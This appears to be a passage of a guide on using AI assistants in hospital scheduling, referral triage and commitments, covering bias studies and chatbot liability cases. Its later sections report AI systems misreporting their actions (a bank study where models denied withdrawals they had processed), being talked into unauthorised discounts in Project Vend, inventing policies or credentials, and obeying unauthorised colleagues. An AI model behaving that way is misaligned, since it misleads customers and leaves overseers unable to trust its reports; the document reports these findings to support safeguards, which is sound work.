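No-show predictions may be poor. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* tested one model on 92,457 primary care patients. It scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* reports 0.90 for a model of children's appointments, but measured it on the project's own validation data. A hospital should test any such model on its own patients before using it to double-book appointments.

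These studies tested prediction and scheduling software, not language models. But an assistant that uses such software will pass on its unfairness, and even a harmless-sounding request like "fill the gaps in Thursday's clinic" could trigger it.

### Fair and predictable shifts

Rosters can be unfair for the same reason. Ben's dislike of late shifts has the lowest weight in the example, so a solver that only minimises the total penalty will keep giving him late shifts. A nurse who never enters preferences can get every unpopular shift without adding to the penalty. The hospital can cap each nurse's share of nights and weekends, and give more weight next month to anyone whose requests it ignored this month.

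A solver also makes it easy to rebuild the whole roster whenever someone is ill. Each new version may score slightly better, but nurses have already arranged childcare and second jobs around the old one. Schneider and Harknett (2019), in *Consequences of Routine Work-Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Well-Being*, surveyed hourly workers in American service jobs. Unstable schedules were more strongly associated with psychological distress, poor sleep and unhappiness than low pay was. A survey can't prove that the schedules caused the distress, and nursing differs from shop work, but the finding is a good reason to weigh the harm of late changes against any improvement in the score.

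The manager can account for the disruption of roster changes by adding a penalty for every published shift that changes. If Chloe calls in sick on Tuesday, the solver will then try to cover her shift with one nurse before moving six people for a slightly better score. The hospital can also freeze the roster a few weeks ahead, after which nobody's shift changes unless they agree.

### What to allow and what to exclude

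In early deployment, the hospital could set these limits:

| Task | The assistant may do alone | It may do with approval | Keep it out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal meetings | Book and move meetings on an agreed list | Move a meeting that clinic staff must attend | Cancelling a meeting that patients' care depends on |
| Patient appointments | Find free slots | Book or move a routine follow-up within the consultant's time limit | Cancelling care, extending the time limit, or double-booking on a predicted absence |
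| Staff rosters | Collect requests and list clashes | Enter a swap that both nurses want, after the rule check | Imposing a shift, refusing leave or publishing a roster |

The table leaves out proposing a full roster because that is decision support, and the assistant changes nothing by doing it. The legal limits on allocating work still apply to every entry, so the assistant shouldn't use lateness or sickness records to propose shifts.

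People should make the decision to cancel care, because a cancelled patient may get worse before anyone notices that she no longer has an appointment. If a consultant is ill, someone with clinical knowledge has to decide which of that day's patients can wait. The assistant can then search for new slots and draft the messages.

An assistant can help find someone to work a shift, but the decision to impose one should stay with the manager. When Thursday night is one nurse short, the assistant can list the nurses who are qualified, rested and below their cap, and draft a message asking who is willing. The manager chooses among those who say yes. If nobody does, the manager has to talk to the staff, because they may know something that isn't in the system. For example, the only nurse listed as free may have just worked three nights on another ward.

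## Prioritisation: deciding who or what is dealt with first

A nurse can see a bad shift on the roster and complain, but a patient who loses her place in a queue usually never finds out. Her letter gives a date in March, and she can't tell from it that 30 people referred after her have earlier dates.

The order in which a cardiology clinic sees patients can matter even if it sees everyone in the end, because a patient with a narrowed heart valve may get worse during an extra month of waiting. If every appointment takes the same time, reordering the queue doesn't change the total time patients spend waiting, so bringing one patient forward always makes others wait longer.

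### Sorting, flagging, ranking and closing

An assistant can do four different things to a queue, and vendors may call any of them "triage":

| Task | Hospital example | What an error does | Highest role in early deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by topic | Send a letter about palpitations to the heart rhythm clinic | The letter sits in the wrong queue until someone returns it | Acting with approval for referrals; acting alone for routine emails |
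| Flagging possible urgency | Mark a letter that mentions fainting | A consultant reads an urgent letter later | Decision support if a consultant reads every letter by a deadline; otherwise retrieval |
| Ranking | Put 40 referrals in order | A seriously ill patient waits behind healthier ones | Retrieval for patients; decision support where delay does little harm |
| Closing or deferring | Remove a patient who hasn't replied to a text | The patient loses her place altogether | Retrieval and drafting |

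Errors in sorting referrals are often easy to spot, because the clinic that receives the wrong letter can send it back. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage* (Cardoso-Teixeira, Ambrósio and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on sorting 3,831 Portuguese eye referrals into 16 symptom categories. But sorting can also set priority. If the rhythm clinic has a four-week wait and the general clinic a twelve-week wait, the choice of clinic largely decides how long the patient waits, so a clerk should confirm it.

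Ranking referrals has already failed the exclusion tests. A flag is easier to check than a ranking because the consultant only has to read the flagged letter. But the assistant may fail to flag an urgent letter, and a consultant will find it in time only by reading every letter before a deadline. If the hospital can't guarantee that, flagging fails the tests too, and retrieval is the only task left for the assistant.

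The hospital can give an assistant more freedom where waiting does little harm. For example, the assistant could propose the sequence for 60 supplier queries that a clerk will answer by Friday anyway. Postponing an equipment repair can put a patient at risk, even though repair requests may look similar to supplier queries.

### What flags do to 1,000 referrals

Suppose 1,000 referral letters are waiting, 50 of them urgent, and the assistant flags 90 per cent of the urgent letters and 20 per cent of the other 950. It would find 45 urgent letters, miss 5 and raise 190 false alarms. Only 19 per cent of the 235 flagged letters would be urgent.

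To be safe, the hospital might let the assistant raise a patient's priority but never lower it. This rule can still cause harm, because every letter that moves forward pushes back the letters it passes. Each of the 5 missed cases can end up behind as many as 235 others, including 190 that aren't urgent.

All 235 flagged letters overtake a missed letter that started at the front of the queue, but the wait doesn't change for one that started at the back. The table gives the average hours of reading before the consultant finishes a letter, assuming that urgent letters are spread evenly through the queue and each letter takes three minutes to read.

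| Letters | In order of arrival | Flagged letters first |
|---|---|---|
| 45 urgent, flagged | 25 hours | 6 hours |
| 5 urgent, missed | 25 hours | 31 hours |
| 190 not urgent, flagged | 25 hours | 6 hours |
| 760 not urgent, not flagged | 25 hours | 31 hours |

Across all 50 urgent letters, the average wait falls from 25 hours of reading to about 8, which is a good argument for using flags. But the average doesn't show that the 5 patients whose letters the assistant missed would have been better off without it. A missed letter from the front of the queue waits for almost 12 more hours of reading, which takes over a week if the consultants have ten hours a week for referrals.

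Flags do more harm if they set the order of appointments directly. If the clinic sees 50 new patients a week, a missed patient could then wait nearly five weeks longer. If a consultant reads the flagged letters first, they can return the 190 false alarms to their old places, so at most 45 flagged patients move ahead of a missed patient. If the consultant also reads the unflagged letters, they can spot the missed case and move her up.

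Reading those 765 unflagged letters takes about 38 hours, and only one in 153 is urgent. A consultant who has read 100 without finding an urgent one may well feel justified in stopping. Stopping would save the hospital most of the reading time, but nobody would find the remaining missed patients.

Setting the assistant to flag more letters reduces the number of urgent cases it misses but makes each flag less reliable. If it found 49 of the 50 urgent cases by also flagging half of the non-urgent letters, it would miss one patient and raise 475 false alarms. The missed patient could then fall behind all 524 flagged patients. Flagging every letter would miss nobody but would leave the order unchanged.

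### When the score measures the wrong thing

An assistant can also rank patients by a measure that only resembles need. The best-known example is an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care. It was an ordinary prediction program, not a language model, but an assistant can make the same mistake if its instructions or data lead it to use the wrong measure.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores an algorithm gave 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile and asked family doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The study compared each patient's score with their health the following year. At the 97th percentile, Black patients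 had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, without using race, and the hospital treated that prediction as a measure of need. The predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, so checking them against actual costs would have revealed little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, competing demands from work and childcare, and discrimination. Patients who couldn't get to a clinic cost less, so the hospital would underestimate their need.

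The researchers measured the effect by simulating a correction that no hospital had made. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of the group put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The researchers also trained new algorithms that did not use race, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to try a target that combined health and cost, which removed 84 per cent of the bias on one measure.

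Family doctors could see more of a patient's record before enrolling them, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9 per cent. The hospital therefore can't rely on a person's approval to correct for a score that predicts the wrong thing.

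In a cardiology queue, poor stand-ins for how ill a patient is might include the number of earlier heart tests, the length of the referral letter and how often someone has phoned for news. These may rise with the severity of illness, but they also depend on who gets tests, which doctors have time to write and who feels able to complain. The consultants should ask of every item in a score whether a seriously ill patient could rate low on it because she has had less care.

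### How language models react to a patient's description

Language models can give different answers for patients who have the same symptoms but different backgrounds. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each one with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected over 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the models sometimes changed how urgently they rated a patient, which tests they suggested and whether they advised a mental health assessment. They recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income ones.

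*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often sent patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. Faster care may help these patients, but unnecessary procedures can hurt them, and giving them priority they don't need delays others in the queue.

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 emergency cases. GPT-5 was no better than the older GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures.

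*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on 9,346 pairs of emergency cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. The models rated each case's urgency from 1 to 5. The two ratings differed in 9.9 to 43.8 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. When they differed, two of the models more often gave the woman the less urgent rating.

Some of these changes were probably random. With name, age and gender removed, Gemini 3 Flash changed its rating in 0.5 per cent of pairs, down from 11.7. DeepSeek-V3.1 still changed its rating in 11.9 per cent, about the same as before, even though the two versions should now have been almost identical. But its changes no longer went against women more often than men, so those details had affected the direction of the changes. Removing age also removes useful clinical information, and all five models then agreed less with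 the hospital's original ratings.

Telling a model to ignore a patient's background is a weak safeguard. Young and Matthews added such an instruction, and it barely altered DeepSeek's tendency to rate women as less urgent. With the instruction, GPT-4.1 Nano changed its rating in 38.1 per cent of pairs, up from 9.9 per cent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made four of the five models change their ratings more often and reduced the accuracy of all five.

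In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) also told their models to judge by clinical severity alone. They used 352 real cases from children's emergency care and added one detail at a time, such as the family's insurance or need for an interpreter. GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model, changed its rating in 40.8 per cent of tests. Some of those tests added details that can matter clinically, such as arrival by ambulance, but the model changed its rating at least as often when the added detail was race or language.

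Larger models and models trained on medical text weren't consistently better. A small model that the researchers had trained further on triage cases changed its rating least often, in 5.3 per cent of tests, compared with 16.0 per cent before the extra training. It still rated about one child in ten as less urgent when the description mentioned a busy night or weekend, which doesn't affect how ill the child is.

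These rates don't apply directly to a cardiology queue. The tests used written emergency cases, while a triage nurse also sees how the patient looks and breathes. A hospital buying an assistant now will probably also get a newer model. But the results varied so much between models, and even between instructions to the same model, that the hospital needs to test the exact product and instructions it plans to use.

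### A bias test for the hospital

The hospital can run most of the test on old referrals before the assistant affects anyone:

1. Collect a few hundred past letters, remove identifying details and have two consultants agree how urgent each one is.
2. Copy each letter and change one attribute, such as gender, neighbourhood, housing or the need for an interpreter. Leave the symptoms alone.
3. Run the unchanged letters several times to see how often the assistant's answer varies by itself.
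4. Add a serious symptom to some letters and check that the assistant responds.
5. Count the changes towards more and less urgent separately for each attribute.

The third step keeps the hospital from mistaking random variation for bias. Aljohani and colleagues dropped one of their ten models because it gave the same rating in all five runs for only 3.7 per cent of cases. The fourth step detects an assistant that seems fair because it ignores any new information. When the researchers added a seizure to each case, their retrained model raised the urgency every time.

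The letters should include difficult cases, because an attribute is more likely to change a close decision than a clear one. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) included borderline cases and cases with misleading clues. In cardiology, a referral that mentions fainting in its last paragraph would serve the same purpose.

Matched letters can't reveal every kind of bias. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have passed a test that changed only the patient's race, because it never used race. The unfairness was already in the patients' records. Similarly, if a woman has had fewer heart tests because she can't reach the clinic, changing the name on her letter won't reveal the effect of those missing tests.

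The hospital therefore also needs results from real patients. For each group, it should calculate the share of urgent patients the assistant failed to flag (the missed-urgent rate). In the example of 1,000 referrals, suppose 40 of the 50 urgent patients speak English and 10 need an interpreter. If the assistant misses 3 English speakers and 2 patients who need an interpreter, the rates are 7.5 and 20 per cent. The gap is worrying, but flagging one more patient who needed an interpreter would have halved the second rate, so the hospital should combine several months of results before drawing a conclusion.

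It should also compare how long different groups wait, from the referral's arrival to the appointment. The comparison should cover patients whom consultants judged equally urgent, and include the longest waits as well as the average. As with overbooked clinics, software that looks efficient overall can leave one group with most of the waiting time.

Comparing each group's average place in the queue isn't enough to tell whether the queue is fair. Suppose eight patients are waiting, four from each of two groups, and each group has one urgent patient. Group A has places 1, 4, 5 and 8, and group B has 2, 3, 6 and 7. Both groups average 4.5, but group A's urgent patient is first and group B's is seventh. Equal averages can also be unfair if one group is sicker, because its patients should then be seen earlier on average.

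Averages can also hide changes in how language models rate individual patients. In the tests by Young and Matthews, the share of patients whom DeepSeek rated as high priority differed by only 2.4 percentage points between women and men. But when changing the gender and name altered the rating, the woman was given the lower priority about twice as often as the man. The average change in GPT-OSS-120B's ratings was almost zero because it rated 20.4 per cent of the children as more urgent and 20.3 per cent as less urgent, but the increases did not help the children whose ratings dropped.

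### What assisted triage can improve

People don't prioritise referrals perfectly either. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, a review of software that reads outpatient referrals, describes manual review as slow and liable to vary with the reviewer's judgement. In *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, Roberts (2026) calls human triage only moderately accurate and reproducible.

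Most tests measure how often a model agrees with doctors. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with doctors on 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital, and the highest raw agreement was 61.7 per cent. Agreement rates don't show whether the model or the doctor was right when they differed, or whether patients would have received care sooner. A hospital testing a model that grades letters should also have several consultants grade the same letters independently, as Roberts did with four rheumatologists, to learn how often they disagree with each other.

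Obermeyer and colleagues make a more useful comparison, between a ranking and real choices. The patients who had joined the care programme accounted for 3.3 per cent of all active chronic conditions in the hospital's sample. The same number of patients chosen by predicted illness would have accounted for 7.6 per cent. A ranking with a better target could therefore have directed the programme to patients with more than twice as many active chronic conditions.

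This was a simulation, and the real choices also depended on practical matters such as eligibility. The doctors who chose the comparison patients were already using the flawed score, so the result doesn't show that an algorithm would beat doctors working without one. Nor is it evidence about language models. But it shows that a well-chosen score can help, which is a reason to test one.

For cardiology, the hospital should compare reading flagged letters first with reading in order of arrival, using the same letters. The main measure is how long urgent letters wait, reported separately for those the assistant misses. A review protocol, *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage*, also includes cases rated too low or too high and harm to patients among its planned outcomes. The hospital needs all of these measures because an assistant could save consultants' time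 while delaying the patients who most need to be seen.

### Safeguards for a queue

Every case needs a maximum waiting time, counted from the day it arrives, however the assistant ranks it. Without one, newer referrals can keep moving ahead of an unflagged one. Suppose a clinic receives 60 referrals a week and has room for 50 patients, and the assistant flags 14. If flagged patients go first, the other 46 compete for 36 places, so the entire weekly shortage of 10 places falls on them.

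The hospital should set separate time limits for reading the letter and for seeing the patient. A consultant with ten hours a week needs five weeks to read 1,000 letters, which is far too long if the assistant misses one urgent case in ten. When many cases approach the limits, a manager has to add clinics or consultants' hours rather than let the software extend the limits.

A consultant may read an unflagged letter quickly because they expect it to be routine. A colleague should therefore audit a random sample of these letters, rereading them without seeing the flag or the first decision. Rereading 100 of the 765 unflagged letters in the earlier example would take five hours and have about an even chance of including at least one of the 5 missed patients. A 95 per cent chance would require rereading about 345. Audits can reveal a pattern of misses over several months, but they won't find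 every patient in time, so they can't replace the reading deadline.

Patients also need a way to challenge their place in the queue. The appointment letter should give the expected wait, list the symptoms that mean they should call sooner, and explain how to ask for a review. A clinician should then read the original referral and any new information. Family doctors should be able to ask on a patient's behalf, because people with time, confidence and fluent English will otherwise appeal more often. For the same reason, the hospital shouldn't feed the number of appeals into the assistant's score.

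The assistant should not be allowed to close or defer a patient's case. A patient who hasn't answered a text may have changed her number or be in another hospital. A second referral may look like a duplicate but report that she has since fainted. The assistant can list possible duplicates, quote the differences and draft a message, but a person should read both referrals before closing either. Anyone who defers a case should also set a new review date, because without one the patient may wait indefinitely, as she would if her case had been closed.

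## Commitments: quotes, refunds, orders and promised dates

The hospital can move a misplaced referral up the queue as soon as somebody notices the mistake, but it can't always withdraw a price, refund or date it has given someone. That person may have the right to hold the hospital to it, or to claim compensation for relying on it. A single message can create that right, even if nobody at the hospital meant to promise anything.

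### How a message creates an obligation

Most business commitments are contracts. One side makes an offer, a definite proposal that will bind it if the other side accepts. Courts generally judge both the offer and the acceptance by how a reasonable person would read the words, whatever the sender privately meant. Suppose a supplier quotes £14,400 for twelve infusion pumps and the buyer's assistant replies, "That's fine, please go ahead." The supplier can reasonably read this as acceptance, even if the buyer only wanted the assistant to acknowledge the email.

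The hospital could be bound by the order even if nobody had authorised the assistant to buy pumps. This depends on whether the assistant had apparent authority, meaning that the hospital's own conduct led the supplier to believe the assistant was authorised. If the assistant has placed orders from the purchasing department's address for months, a supplier has some reason to think it is allowed to place this one. An internal limit of £500 gives the hospital little protection if the supplier didn't know about it. Lawyers developed this doctrine for human agents, such as sales staff. Since software isn't a legal person, a court may skip the question of authority and treat the assistant's message as the hospital's own.

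Negligent misrepresentation is a careless false statement that causes financial loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. A claim for it doesn't require a contract. For example, a patient who pays nothing for her care may have no contract with the hospital, but she may still have a claim if the assistant wrongly tells her that the hospital refunds train fares and she buys a £90 ticket because of it.

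An article on Mondaq argues that organisations shape how far people can reasonably rely on a chatbot. People have less reason to rely on a public page that gives opening hours than on an assistant that greets them by name inside their account and states a payment deadline. The article also describes the risk that an assistant will fail to act on a message it receives. Under an American rule on electronic payments, for example, a customer who reports an error by phone can start a process that the bank must follow. If a customer tells a chatbot "that transfer was not mine" and the chatbot only replies politely, the bank may miss a legal deadline without having said anything false. At the hospital, a supplier's notice of a price rise or a patient's formal complaint could be missed in the same way.

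### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case about a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but it linked to a page that said the airline didn't accept requests after travel.

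Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- it made the statement negligently;
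- Moffatt reasonably relied on it;
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, including a chatbot. The link to the correct page didn't help Air Canada's case, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another.

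The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. The damages equalled the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare with taxes. In effect, Air Canada had to honour the chatbot's offer, although the tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a contract.

The decision has little weight as a precedent because it came from one member of a small claims tribunal, in a case argued without lawyers. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a mailing list of law academics, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the effect of clear terms remains an important open question, and a company that produced them might do better. But the tribunal applied ordinary rules about careless statements, and many other legal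 systems have similar rules.

### The Hamm ruling

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany decided a case against Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. Its two managing directors are doctors known to the public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. The company's chatbot answered questions and offered to book appointments. In April 2025 it told a user that both men were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then gave them two other specialist titles that don't exist. Neither man had completed specialist training.

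The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify under the German law against misleading commercial practices and has published the judgment. Aesthetify argued mainly that the chatbot worked autonomously, that the chatbot had learned only from accurate company texts, and that consumers know AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles.

The court held that the answers were the company's own commercial acts, because the company ran the chatbot and had enough control over it. As evidence of that control, it noted that Aesthetify had easily fixed the problem after the complaint by adding an instruction and a filter that blocked the word for "specialist". Patients considering cosmetic treatment were obviously likely to ask about qualifications, so the company should have prevented false answers before the chatbot went live. The court also rejected the argument about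 consumers, because it thought many people place particular trust in a computer's answer, seeing machines as less prone to error.

The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay the association €260 in costs. Aesthetify had fixed the chatbot, but the court still issued the order because the company had refused to sign an undertaking with a penalty attached.

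No patient sued, so the ruling doesn't establish that a patient could claim damages or enforce a chatbot's promise. The court also left open whether a company is responsible for a false answer that a user provokes with leading questions. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment wasn't final in June, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

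DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the two cases may be part of a trend towards holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements. Neither decision went that far. The Canadian tribunal found that Air Canada had been careless, and the German court applied a law on misleading practices. DLA Piper knew of no similar American ruling in June 2026, but California's AB 316, passed in 2025, already bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

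### Harm without a lawsuit

A false statement can harm an organisation even if nobody sues. In April 2025, a support bot at Cursor, a company that makes AI software for programmers, told a customer that each subscription now covered only one device. The bot had invented the policy, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The claim spread on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, before a co-founder corrected it. An invented restriction can drive customers away without giving them anything to claim, so a hospital that counts only claims and refunds would miss the harm.

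A car dealer in Toronto kept to an offer its chatbot had made because of bad publicity. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* describes how "Quinn from BMW Toronto" texted a customer an offer of $27,162.79 for his car. A salesperson then rang to say that Quinn was a chatbot and the real offer was $20,000. The dealer honoured the higher figure after the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about it.

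According to the sales manager, Quinn could only relay offers that staff had made, and a colleague's unclear message had led it to mistake the balance of the customer's loan for an offer. A company can therefore make a false promise through an assistant that has no power to negotiate. Quinn's human-sounding name and the appointment to "lock in" the deal also made the offer easier to believe.

### American rules on electronic agents

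In the United States, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model statute that nearly every state has enacted, sets out how software can make contracts. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does. Section 14 allows an electronic agent to form a contract with a person or another program, even if nobody saw the terms. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which, according to the official commentary, includes the acts of the person's electronic agent. An American hospital therefore can't escape an order merely because no employee read it.

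Similarly, under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (as reproduced by Justia), a contract can't be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN doesn't define when an action is attributable, so courts have to decide that under other law.

Section 10 of UETA gives a person a limited right to undo a mistake. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* is one state's version. Suppose a patient means to buy one private physiotherapy session through an American hospital's assistant but buys ten. She can undo the purchase if:

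1. the assistant gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error;
2. she promptly tells the hospital about it once she finds out;
3. she takes reasonable steps to return anything she received;
4. she hasn't used it or benefited from it.

This right belongs to an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's software. It doesn't help the hospital if its own assistant sells ten sessions for the price of one. The hospital would then have to rely on the contract and the general law of mistake, which is usually much harder to use. Under the Maine Legislature's *§9410. Effect of change or error*, the parties can't agree to remove the individual's right. A screen that shows the quantity and total and lets the patient correct them is more useful than small print, because it prevents some errors and meets the law's requirement.

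### When the other side should have known

If the assistant makes an obvious mistake, the hospital may be able to escape the contract by showing that the other side knew. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered how this applies to software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and in 2017 a fault cut its pricing program off from outside market prices. Software belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, then sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

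Neither side's staff had known about the trades as they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew and believed when he wrote the program, since it could only follow his instructions. He had included an extreme price in case market data ran out, not to exploit someone's mistake, so Quoine lost. One judge disagreed, arguing that any sensible trader who saw the prices would have recognised a serious error.

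The majority's test is hard to apply to a language model. Nobody writes its replies in advance, so there may be no programmer's belief about a particular discount to examine.

In 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, adopted a model law on automated contracting that avoids this problem. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes a system's action to the party that uses the system. However, the other party can't rely on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew this or should have known. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

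This test would suit a case from Reddit, reported in the Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*. A British shop owner claimed that a customer had talked his chatbot into a 25 per cent discount, negotiated it up to 80 per cent, and ordered over £8,000 of goods. The owner's account is unverified, but if it's true, the customer would struggle to argue that he thought the shop had expected this. Moffatt, by contrast, had no reason to suspect an error, because a refund within 90 days sounds like an ordinary airline policy. Plausible mistakes may therefore cost an organisation the most in claims.

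### How well models keep to limits and promises

IMDA warns that an assistant might not keep to limits that exist only in its instructions. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested this in a simulated bank with a 40-section manual. Four fairly small models each worked through 156 cases in five set-ups, for a total of 3,120 trials. In one set-up the model had to search for the relevant policy, and in another a second copy of the model reviewed every action. The tools never blocked a forbidden action, so the results show what the models tried to do.

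The models broke a rule in 287 trials, or about 9 per cent. In 26 per cent of those violations, the model also told the customer it hadn't taken the action it had just taken. In a typical case, a customer asked to withdraw from a loan after the deadline, and the model processed the withdrawal. When the customer then asked for an exception, the model said it was too late and it couldn't help. A supervisor reading only the conversation would think the model had correctly refused.

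Huyut calls this finding exploratory. The customer's second message was scripted as if the model had refused, which may have prompted some of the denials. Two other language models did the labelling, though their labels mostly agreed with those of a person who checked 100 trials. Even so, the hospital should compare the assistant's messages with its action log. Better still, the software could write "We have refunded £6" itself once the payment has gone through.

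The bank let its assistant refund up to €50 in fees per conversation, or €200 for a business. The models handled 87 to 96 per cent of these cases correctly, depending on the set-up. They did worse when they had to count days, handling 67 to 71 per cent of loan withdrawals correctly, which had a 14-day limit. The reviewing model reduced overall violations from 9.6 to 6.4 per cent but didn't help with loan withdrawals, probably because it made the same mistakes with dates. Stronger models may well count better, since these ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. But ordinary code can calculate a deadline or add up refunds reliably, so the hospital has no reason to leave either to a model.

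Customers can also get an assistant to relax its limits by asking repeatedly. In Project Vend (2025), Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude gave staff a 25 per cent discount even though nearly all its customers were staff, let people talk it into further discounts, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. After an employee questioned the discounts, it announced that it would stop them, but was offering them again within days. In a later phase, Anthropic added a second model to manage the shopkeeper, but the manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. The customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed testing the shop, so they were hardly typical, but some members of the public will also keep asking an assistant that can waive fees.

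An assistant has to keep track of its promises as well as its spending. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in a simulated office chat. A colleague asked the assistant to do something later, such as book a room once the agenda was final, and the assistant agreed. In most of the 1,440 trials, someone then tried to cancel the promise. Under the study's rule, only the person who had received the promise, or someone authorised by that person or the organisation, could cancel it.

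With no written policy on cancellations, two of the larger models dropped a promised task in 83 and 89 per cent of trials when an unauthorised colleague told them to. A small model made the opposite mistake in 69 per cent of trials, carrying out the task even after the person who had asked for it cancelled, often having acknowledged the cancellation a few messages earlier. The models also dropped promises that nobody had cancelled in 8 to 64 per cent of trials, although one badly specified task accounted for part of this.

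A one-paragraph policy stopped most unauthorised cancellations by the larger models, but it didn't fix the smaller models' failure to stop. Keeping a list of promises helped more with that problem, eliminating it in four of the five models tested with it. Adding the list to the policy raised one model's accuracy from 49 to 83 per cent.

The hospital should keep such a list outside the conversation. If the assistant tells a patient that the clinic will send a new date after her scan, the list should record her name, the promise, the scan date and the clerk responsible. If a colleague says "she doesn't need it any more", the clerk should check with the patient.

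### Whether disclaimers work

Many companies put a line such as "AI can make mistakes" beneath a chatbot. The two court cases suggest that such a notice offers limited protection, though neither tested one directly. Air Canada lost even though it had linked to the correct policy, and the court in Hamm didn't accept that consumers already distrust AI answers. The article on Mondaq treats a disclaimer as one fact among several. A disclaimer may count for little if the assistant answers confidently, can access the customer's account and makes it hard to reach a person.

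The patient also can't tell from a general warning which answer is wrong. If every reply carries the same warning, she can either ignore it or check every answer, and an assistant whose every answer needs checking is of little use to her.

A specific statement about what a message means is more likely to work. For example, "We are holding this slot, but it isn't booked yet" changes what the patient can reasonably believe, so she knows not to arrange a day off work yet. The statement has to appear next to the date and match what the hospital does. If the hospital always treats held slots as booked, patients will learn to do the same.

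Disclaimers should work best with suppliers, because the hospital can agree on the rules with them beforehand. Its supply agreements could state that only an order with a number from the purchasing system binds the hospital. A supplier that has signed this would struggle to argue that it relied on an email without one. The hospital must still follow its own rule, because accepting and paying for pumps that were ordered without a number could create a contract.

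### Four commitments at the hospital

The table applies the exclusion tests and these findings to four commitments. The amounts are illustrative.

| Commitment | Highest role in early deployment | Limit | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote a published price | Acting alone, if software copies the price from the current list | No discounts or estimates | "Today's list price is £60 a session. We will confirm the price when you book." |
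| Offer a provisional date | Acting with approval | One slot per patient, held for 48 hours | "We are holding Thursday at 10.20 for you. It isn't booked until the clinic confirms it." |
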